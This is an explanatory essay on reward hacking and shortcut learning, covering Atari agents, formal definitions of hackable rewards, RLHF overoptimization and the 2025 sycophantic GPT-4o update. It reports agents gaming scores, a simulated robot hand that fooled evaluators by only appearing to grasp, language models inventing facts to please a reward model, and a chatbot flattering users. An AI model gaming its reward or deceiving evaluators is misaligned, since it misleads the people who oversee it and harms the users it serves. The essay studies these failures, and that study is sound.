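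The Elevator Action loop is just as hard to classify. The player survives by repeating a series of jumps and ducks, which looks like skill. But according to the University of Texas at Austin page, the player sometimes touches a bullet and even begins its death animation without dying, so the loop may rely on a bug. An agent that trains only on the score cannot distinguish a flaw in the program from a rule of the game.

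### What separates a hack from skill?

Breakout gives points for knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. The best Breakout player in *Back to Basics* makes a hole at one side of the wall and sends the ball through to the space behind, where it bounces around and quickly scores many points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues remark that the best reinforcement learning agents play similarly. DQN was one of these agents. It learned to dig the tunnel without being told to, just as the boat learned to go to the lagoon, and DQN's makers presented the tunnel as an achievement.

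Surprise therefore does not make a tactic a hack. Surprising tactics do not always score well, either. In Beam Rider, where enemies approach along lanes, one evolved player flicked the joystick left and right to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. But it had to leave this position to shoot, and it scored about 1,440 points, compared with a human record of 23,020.

Using a bug is not a reliable sign of a hack either. Murphy's program found that Mario defeats an enemy whenever he touches it while moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. In one scene, Mario bounces off an enemy this way and reaches a platform he would otherwise have missed. The programmers probably did not intend this, but it helps him get through the level, which is what a player wants. Even pausing had a proper use in Bubble Bobble, where the program paused for about a thousand frames when its situation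 looked bad, until its search found a promising continuation. It then resumed and killed three monsters in quick succession.

Some researchers have been troubled by how little a high-scoring program can do. In Centipede, a program that moves up and to the right while firing in every frame scores 12,890 points, compared with 11,963 for a professional game tester and 8,390 for DQN. *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018) describes a program that does much the same in the opposite corner, where most enemies cannot reach it, without using any input from the screen. Programs evolved from it learned to dodge approaching enemies, but mostly returned to the corner afterwards. The paper calls such simplicity "disconcerting" because these players do not seem to have learned anything about the game.

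But a simple tactic can be a good one. In Kung-Fu Master, a program from the same paper mostly repeats a crouching punch and occasionally steps sideways. It can score 57,800, compared with the tester's 22,736. Crouching avoids half of the bullets, and the punch is enough to beat the enemies. One of the researchers tried the tactic by hand, scored better than by playing normally, and now uses only that attack. Hausknecht and colleagues had evolved a similar player that stayed in one place and hit whatever came near. It scored 99,800, while the best human score they could find was 65,130. They still listed it among their method's weaknesses because it never explored the map.

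A more useful test is whether a strategy scores points by achieving the game's aim or at its expense. Sending the ball through a tunnel to get behind the wall in Breakout and circling a lagoon in a boat race are both unplanned ways of scoring. By this test, the tunnel is skill because it helps the player knock out bricks, which is the aim of the game. Circling the lagoon is a hack because the boat gives up the race.

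In some games, people could reasonably disagree about the aim. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, so their agents focused on large ones. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the high-scoring mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the spot where enemies appear to collect points for killing them. The researchers observe that such behaviour sometimes interferes with the main objective, but many human players would consider it clever.

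Whether a player that repeats one action in Centipede has found a loophole depends on the goal. Someone who only wants to shoot centipedes and stay alive has little reason to object. But researchers built ALE to find methods that learn to act on what is on the screen, and this player doesn't use the screen at all. The reward was adequate for the game, but a high score was poor evidence of the ability researchers wanted to measure.

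### A formal definition of a hackable reward

These cases leave open whether the games had unusually careless scoring or whether almost any score would have had loopholes. Skalse and colleagues address this mathematically by comparing two reward functions, a proxy and a true one. With V(π) again standing for the value of a policy π, the pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

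$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy value but lowers the true value. In CoastRunners, π could be finishing the race and π′ circling in the lagoon. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

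Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, provided that chance plays no part in which rooms the robot cleans. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so even if it leaves the kitchen dirty, the owner values the result at least as much as that of the lower-scoring plan.

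That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy counts only the attic, so it scores them 1 and 0.9 and ranks the first higher. The owner values them at 1 and 1.9 and would much rather have the second. Even a small loss in the attic can reverse the ranking, because the gain in the kitchen can be arbitrarily large by comparison.

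The main theorem generalizes this. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. The abstract of Skalse and colleagues mentions only the trivial case. A proxy that ranks all policies as the true reward does is also safe, but it is little help to someone looking for a simpler substitute because it has to reproduce every preference.

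The proof relies on a policy's value being linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. The value is the sum of each situation-action pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the pair occurs. Stochastic policies can shift these frequencies by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction the environment allows. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small shift will raise one total and lower the other. Considering only policies that are close to the best by the proxy does not prevent this, because such shifts are still possible among them.

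The result is different if the agent has only a finite number of policies to choose from, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two of these policies behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The second cleaning proxy is an example. Finding one in practice is harder, since a designer would need to know a good deal about the true reward to check it.

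Unlike a collection of anecdotes, the theorem supports the conclusion that proxy rewards normally have loopholes in the strict sense, even when the game is carefully designed and has no bugs. If a team removed the lagoon from CoastRunners, the score would still rank some pairs of policies differently than the race would.

A score can be hackable without agents usually finding a serious loophole in it. The definition counts a reversal even if the true value falls by a negligible amount or no training method would ever move between the two policies. It is also symmetric, so it counts strange behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find while increasing the proxy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge these limits, saying that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking." By their definition, the Breakout score is almost certainly hackable too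 if someone's idea of good play differs from it at all, yet the tunnel did no harm. The mathematics also takes the true reward as given, but nobody has written one down for most Atari games.

A later definition, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), starts from a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This excludes trivial reversals, but whether a policy counts as hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. If the true reward in CoastRunners is for finishing, the circling boat counts as hacking when compared with ordinary human racers, who do better, but not when compared with a boat that steers at random and also never finishes.

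## Did learning the reward from human feedback close the loopholes?

After seeing agents exploit game scores, researchers tried replacing the score with a reward learned from people's judgments. On Atari, this mostly prevented lasting exploitation as long as people kept providing new judgments. The same method later became a standard way to train chatbots, where new judgments have reduced exploitation but not eliminated it.

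OpenAI's post about the circling boat suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's play, and Clark and Amodei thought that even a little of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, which would probably favour finishing because racing games usually reward it.

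Clark and Amodei also warned that an agent that had learned from games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving it as unimportant where the stakes were higher. They added that a neural network supplying the reward might give high values to situations that nobody wanted. They raised this second problem while discussing rewards transferred from other games, but it applies equally to networks trained on human feedback, and two research teams soon ran into it.

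### How comparisons become a reward

A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from human judgments to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. The agent then trains on its predictions instead of the game score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the method to Atari games with a cycle of four steps:

1. The agent plays, and the software picks out pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long.
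2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit the judgments collected so far.
4. The agent trains to increase the predicted reward, which changes how it plays and so produces new kinds of clips to compare.

The reward model gives a number for each step, and adding up the 25 numbers gives a total for the clip. If the totals for clips A and B are R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

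$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the probability that one beats the other.

Suppose clip A shows the agent winning a point in Pong and clip B shows it missing the ball. Early in training, a reward model might give A a total of 0.5 and B a total of 1.5, which means it predicts that a person will choose A with a probability of only 0.27. The person chooses A, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising A's total and lowering B's. If the totals move to 1.4 and 0.6, the predicted probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

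The network predicts reward from the screen image, so this adjustment also changes its predictions for similar-looking screens. A few thousand comparisons can therefore provide rewards for millions of steps, but a mistake can spread just as widely. A comparison also records only which clip is better, not by how much. If one clip is worth 10 points, the result is the same whether the other is worth 11 or 100.

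### What happened when the feedback stopped

Christiano and colleagues paid contractors to compare 5,500 pairs of clips in each of seven Atari games, which took up to about five hours per game. The researchers blacked out the score on the screen so that the networks couldn't read it. They also ran versions in which a program chose the clip that had earned more points. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

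People could also ask for something that the score did not reward. In the racing game Enduro, the player earns points by passing other cars, but after about 1,300 comparisons, an agent learned to drive level with them. This is the closest result in the paper to a fix for CoastRunners, because the people giving feedback wanted something other than points and largely got it.

The researchers then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. The program had supplied the labels, so human error did not cause this. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, and a reward model trained on them captured only part of the real reward. Pong's own score rewards winning points, so the loop came from the learned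 reward.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of an expert player and tested nine games. Each agent played for 50 million steps and learned from up to 6,800 labels, 500 of them at the start and the rest spread over training. The clips were again about 1.7 seconds long, with the score blacked out, and in most runs a program labelled them.

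The recordings helped most in games where an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained only on comparisons made no progress. But imitation without comparisons did poorly in most games, and the agents also picked up the expert's limitations. The expert never sent the ball behind the wall in Breakout, so when the researchers automatically labelled the expert's clips as better than the agent's, performance fell. An agent that imitated people would probably have finished the boat race but might never have found the Breakout tunnel.

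Ibarz and colleagues also froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch, without further human feedback. This did not help significantly in any game, although a fully trained reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

These reward models had learned from the full set of labels, so a lack of late clips, the cause in Pong, does not fully explain their failure. Timing was part of the cause. The models' predictions matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if the model predicts a reward just before the player picks up a key, the agent can keep earning that reward by hovering next to the key without taking it.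 The new agents probably also reached situations that no one had judged, because the original agent had never produced them.

The exploits did not last when feedback continued. Once an agent began to use one often, it appeared in the clips, those clips received unfavorable labels, and the reward model changed. Scores still dropped at times while predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the scores recovered.

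### Does live feedback prevent reward hacking?

Ibarz and colleagues say their results suggest that live human feedback is "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games." The experiments support a narrower claim, because most of the feedback came from a program that labelled play using the true score. An agent therefore couldn't get favorable labels from it with play that only looked good.

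When contractors labelled the data, agents performed clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect in most other games. Their preferences also differed from the game score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the score does not punish, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted.

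More feedback of the same kind would not have corrected the agent that dropped the ball, because that feedback had taught it to. This was reward hacking if judged by the game score, since the agent earned more learned reward by playing worse. But the contractors had preferred hitting the ball, so the agent was doing roughly what they had asked for.

Something similar happened in Seaquest, even with the program's labels. The researchers hid the end of each game from the agent, because it would have given away information about the task, and replaced it with a small penalty in the program's labels. An agent that never surfaced ran out of air and took the penalty, but the extra time for shooting more than made up for it. No agent in any of their set-ups learned to surface. With the learned reward, the score was about 500, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the real reward.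 This is a clear case of a reward that stayed misspecified despite continuous feedback, although Ibarz and colleagues do not list it under reward hacking.

The researchers could find these failures only because they had the true score for comparison. The method is meant for tasks that have no score. Without one in Hero, a developer watching the frozen reward model would have seen predicted reward climb and had little reason to worry.

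Atari games are also unusually easy to judge from a short clip. A contractor can usually see within two seconds whether a brick has broken or a ship has blown up. But in Q\*bert, Christiano and colleagues' agent never got past the first level with human labels, and they suspect that the clips were too confusing. They had told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent got there. That instruction makes labels more consistent, but it could hide a score loop. A clip of the boat knocking over targets in the lagoon might well look better than one of it crossing open water towards the finish. Neither team tested CoastRunners, and whether a little feedback would have stopped the circling depends on what the judges would have been shown and told.

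Live feedback also fails if the agent can mislead the person giving it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a blog post about the 2017 work, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes the general problem that training on evaluators' judgments can reward bad behaviour that looks better to them than it is. Written answers leave much more room for this than an Atari screen does, because readers often cannot tell whether an answer is true.

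### What carried over to language models

In language models, as in Atari, training hard against a fixed reward model leads to exploitation, and fresh feedback reduces it. The hope that fresh feedback would be enough to prevent exploitation did not hold up.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the first effect. Because human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, they used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

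$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the language model's output has moved from where it started. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and then falls, even though the smaller model's predictions keep rising. The peak comes at a distance of about 7 if α is three times β, and about 20 if it is four times β. Larger reward models had a smaller β and so could withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues called the decline *overoptimization*. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same pattern in Hero, but here the curve is smooth enough to predict.

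The problem also occurs without a reward model. Some later methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits the results of these methods.

Collecting more comparisons in advance helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The improvement they could achieve grew roughly in proportion to

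$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization brings no real gain and risks making the model worse. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable improvement by about 41%.

Collecting new comparisons as the model changes works better, as it did in Atari. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of gathering comparisons of the latest model's answers, retraining the reward model and training the language model again. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every version they tried.

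Recovering from overoptimization was also harder than in Atari. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's language model, a model that had badly overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. Restarting each round from the original language model, while keeping all the old comparisons, was more reliable. Their models were small (the language model had 410 million parameters), so larger ones may recover more easily.

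In experiments reported in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found that true quality usually stopped improving rather than collapsing, which they attribute to a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in predicted reward was not matched by any gain in the gold score. The language models learned different behaviours depending on the reward model's weakness. One reward model favoured confident details, and language models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in at least 97% of test questions. Another favoured a show of diligence, and language models trained on it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, depending on the language model.

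Wang and colleagues also tested occasional checks during training. A checked answer received the gold reward, minus a penalty if the reward model had overrated it by too much. With 20% of answers checked and a small penalty, the trained model's answers beat the original's 71% of the time. With 2% checked and a penalty ten times as large, they won 67% of the time, about the same as with no checks. Frequent checks worked better than rare checks with a large penalty, which fits the Atari results. But every check relied on the gold model, just as the Atari labels had relied on the true score.

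### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out errors in human ratings. Their gold model defines what is good, so its labels are correct by definition, but people sometimes give high ratings to answers that do not serve them well. In April 2025, such ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT.

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

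OpenAI had plenty of feedback from the people the product was meant to serve. That feedback was part of the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The contractors who rewarded hitting the ball in Pong had misled their agent in much the same way, but Ibarz and colleagues could see the damage in the game score. OpenAI had no equivalent score, and none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the trial users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

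The trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that when developers train models and evaluators in response to each other, the two can end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

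Another problem was too much focus on short-term feedback, as OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A single reply that agrees with an angry user may seem supportive, and its effect might become clear only after weeks of similar replies. Similarly, a two-second clip can show a boat hitting a target without showing that it is going in circles.

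OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, concluded within two days that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing it on April 28. Continued human attention caught the fault, roughly as it had in the Atari games, but by then the public was already using the model.

Ibarz and colleagues' contractors labelled new clips about every six hours, so the reward model could be updated while the agent was still learning. Correcting a reward can take much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal had accidentally favoured such words. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. By the time OpenAI found the cause and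 removed the signal, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it.

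## Were high-scoring agents playing the way they seemed to?

The boat circling in its lagoon scored well because the game gave points for the wrong thing. Other agents had a sound reward but scored well by replaying a memorized sequence of moves, or by following a cue that happened to accompany the right move. Their scores look like a skilled player's, and the difference shows only when someone changes the game.

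### Playing from memory

Machado and colleagues used a program they call the Brute to measure how much an agent can gain from the console's determinism. The Brute stores the action sequences it has tried as a tree, along with the points each branch earned. A sequence always earns the same points, so one try is enough to establish its value. The Brute replays the best sequence so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for a better one, and does not need to interpret what is on the screen.

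After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix to DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders to DQN's 673. It did worse than DQN in the other three games tested. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a ten-lane road, it scored 1.1 to DQN's 32.2. But in an earlier experiment with a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

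Machado and colleagues then repeated the test with sticky actions, which gave each frame a 0.25 chance of repeating the previous action. A new action takes effect immediately three times out of four, and is late by two frames or more only one time in 16. An agent that watches the screen can see the delay and adjust, but the delays add up for an agent replaying a memorized sequence. The chance that ten changes of action in a row all take effect immediately is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

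With sticky actions, The Brute's average score fell to 308 in Asterix, where random play earns about 210, and to 148 in Space Invaders, about the same as random play. DQN's scores barely changed, at 3,123 and 687. A third method, which learns from hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost about a fifth of its score in both games, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that use the screen.

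Starting each game after a random number of idle steps works less well than sticky actions. The game is deterministic once play begins, so programs like the Brute still score well, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would disrupt memorized sequences, but in Q\*bert a single random hop can send the player off the edge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can release the joystick, and the unwanted move will probably stop in time.

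Memorization also affected methods not designed to memorize. Machado and colleagues reproduce a test by Hausknecht and Stone on evolved neural networks like those that found the endless loops in Gopher and Krull. Networks evolved in the deterministic games did significantly worse when the testers added mild randomness. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the added randomness.

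### Pong without watching the ball

Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores the screen, but not one that relies on the wrong part of it, as some agents did in Pong.

In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation above 99% between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball. An agent can therefore put its own paddle in roughly the right place by copying its opponent. The opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

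The researchers discovered this while building agents whose decisions people can read. Their agents received a list of the objects on the screen, computed relations between them, such as distance and speed, and chose an action with a small neural network. They then converted that network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball.

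To find out whether ordinary agents did the same, Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent while it went on playing. Agents that learned from the screen and decision-tree agents both dropped to about the level of random play. The researchers then trained a new decision-tree agent without information about the opponent. It played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden, so the ball alone provides enough information to play.

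Hiding a paddle also shows the agent a picture it has never seen, which could confuse it even if it had been following the ball. Another version of the game avoids most of this problem by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 in this version. The maximum score is 21, and random play scores about −21. An agent that followed the ball should have found the game easier, since a motionless opponent is easier to beat. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, fell only from 9 to 6, so the shortcut was not inevitable.

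Pong's reward matches the aim of the game, giving the agent a point for getting the ball past the opponent and taking one away for missing it. But as long as the opponent follows the ball, the agent can earn almost the same reward by following the opponent's paddle, so training gives it little reason to follow the ball instead. Training against opponents that move in different ways would probably help, but a larger reward for winning would not.

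### What heat maps can and cannot show

To check what information an agent uses, researchers often make a *heat map*, also called a saliency or importance map, which marks the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. Heat maps of the Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles. Someone checking them would have concluded that the agents used everything a good player should watch.

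The maps may have been accurate, since an agent might use the ball for some purposes and the opponent's paddle for most. But a heat map shows where the network is sensitive, not how it uses the information. Two agents could produce similar maps even if one followed the ball with its paddle and the other followed its opponent's paddle.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps to explain agents' behaviour and found that many of the explanations were subjective or impossible to disprove. They then tested hypotheses drawn from three kinds of saliency map by considering what would happen if the game were different. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it.

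Heat maps can still lead researchers to a real discovery. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines a network that played Atari's Pinball better than people did. Late in training, the maps concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and no longer marked the flippers, which players normally use to hit the ball. The researchers watched the games and found that the agent never needed the flippers. It moved the ball close to a switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would register a "tilt" after a few hard shoves and stop the player from scoring, but the agent had learned to stay below the tilt threshold in Atari's software.

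The map was useful in Pinball because it left a flipper unmarked, which was surprising and easy for anyone to check by watching the game. In Pong, the map showed exactly what people expected, so they had no reason to look further.

Lapuschkin and colleagues call the Pinball trick a "game loophole", and it belongs with the score loops in Krull and Q\*bert. The agent was using the ball and the switch correctly, and a better reward or a stricter tilt rule would have stopped it. The same paper describes a clearer case of shortcut learning in a program that classified photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a tag naming their source, and the program had learned to rely on it. When the researchers removed the tag, the program could no longer recognize the horse, and when they pasted one onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program classified it as a horse.

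Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. The name fits the photograph program and the Pong agent better than the Pinball agent.

### Early tests on altered games

Researchers were testing agents on altered Atari games by 2018. Many cartridges include extra modes that their designers added for variety, and Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used these as ready-made tests in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018). They trained DQN for 50 million frames on the default versions of four games, then tested it on nine other versions without further training.

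A DQN agent trained on the default version of Freeway scored about 31 there. The same agent scored 15.8 in a version where some of the cars speed up and slow down, while a DQN agent trained on that version from the start scored 29.9. In another version, with buses and faster, heavier traffic, the transferred agent scored 0.2. Repeating the best single action throughout the game scored 5.0. The agent had evidently learned something more specific than moving up while avoiding cars.

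Farebrother and colleagues also tested the agent at intervals during training. In two of the three altered versions of Freeway, its score rose and then fell, even as it kept improving on the default version. This is the usual sign of *overfitting*, in which a system adapts to details of its training examples that do not carry over to new ones. Two standard remedies, randomly switching off parts of the network during training and penalizing large weights, raised the transferred scores in seven of the nine versions, but usually not to the level of an agent trained from scratch on the same version.

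The network had still learned something it could reuse. The researchers took an agent trained with these remedies and gave it another 50 million frames of training on the version of Freeway with buses. It scored 25.4, while an agent trained there from scratch for 100 million frames scored only 7.5.

Most of the altered versions were harder than the originals, with faster cars or bricks that stayed invisible until the ball hit them. A person who switched to them without practice would probably score lower too. A drop in score therefore doesn't show that the agent had learned to play the original game in the wrong way.

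### Making the games easier

Blüml and colleagues reversed the test by making the games easier. An agent that has learned the skills a game requires should not do worse when some of the dangers are removed.

Their software, HackAtari, changes values in the console's memory while a game is running, without altering the closed game code. To make the opponent in Pong stand still, the researchers first found the memory location that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value shows the ball moving towards the agent, the software replaces the opponent's vertical position with its previous one. HackAtari has more than 200 such variations, which change colours, remove enemies, freeze moving objects or rearrange the scene.

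The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 plays per variation. The agents had trained only on the original games, most of the agents for 200 million frames. All the methods did worse overall on the altered games, although IMPALA's pooled score stayed above the expert human reference.

For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online. Each participant practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes and was then tested for 15 minutes on the original and 15 minutes on one altered version. According to the paper's appendix, 160 people finished and the analysis includes 128 of them, an average of about 8.5 per game. Participants received £7, plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores.

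The results for eight of the games show how differently people and agents responded. Each entry gives the average score in the original game, then in the altered one.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player turned red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turned red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
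| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |

Because some changes make points easier or harder to get by chance, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play before comparing versions:

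$$\text{change} = \frac{(\text{altered} - \text{random}_{\text{altered}}) - (\text{original} - \text{random}_{\text{original}})}{|\text{original} - \text{random}_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Freeway, random play scores 0 in the original game and about 0.5 with the cars stopped. Relative to these baselines, people's scores rose by 99% with the cars stopped and IMPALA's rose by about 4%, while DQN's fell by 102%, to slightly below random play.

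By this measure, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 games, and the other deep agents generally lost more. IMPALA's raw score also fell sharply in nine of those 10 games. In the tenth, Bowling, its raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 in the altered version.

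Percentages can exaggerate the contrast, because the participants were beginners whose scores had little room to fall. In Boxing, they lost narrowly in the original game and by a slightly wider margin in the altered one. But raw scores also show a large difference. IMPALA outscored the participants in 12 of the 15 original games but only five of the altered ones.

### Does a drop in score mean misalignment?

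Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents' policies are "misaligned", meaning that they choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that difficulty cannot explain a failure on a version of a game that people find easier, so the agent must have been relying on a shortcut. This argument answers the main objection to the 2018 tests well, but it does not rule out other explanations, and several of the 15 games seem to need a different one.

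Some agents may have failed to recognize what they were looking at. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red made little difference to the score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, which went from 391 to 413, but turning the ball and paddle red cut it to 4. The agent relied on the ball and paddle, as a Breakout player should, and failed when they looked different. This is a serious weakness, but it is hard to call it playing for the wrong reasons. Similarly, a change of colours in River Raid made all five deep agents tested score below random play.

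Visual fragility cannot explain all of the failures. Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of raw images. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as expected, but most gameplay changes still greatly reduced their scores. The decision-tree agents were the most robust of them, losing less than 30% in nine of the 15 games.

People also know things that an agent has had no chance to learn, such as that a parked car won't hit them. A Freeway agent has only seen moving cars, so it may wait for a stopped car to pass. Waiting for a gap is sensible in the original game, so an agent could fail this way without having used any shortcut. Scores also depend on exactly how the game is changed. In a second version, with the stopped cars at the edge of the screen, PPO scored 39, up from 31 in the original, while IMPALA dropped to 11. With the cars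 stopped elsewhere, PPO had scored about 8 and IMPALA 35. Testing agents on only one altered version of each game could therefore give a misleading ranking.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the way earns more points than the rescue. Agents learned to stay at the bottom and punch, and their scores fall to almost nothing when HackAtari removes the monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues fixed the behaviour by adding a reward for getting closer to the joey, after which their agent completed the level. Counting this behaviour as a shortcut rather than reward misspecification would suggest the wrong fix.

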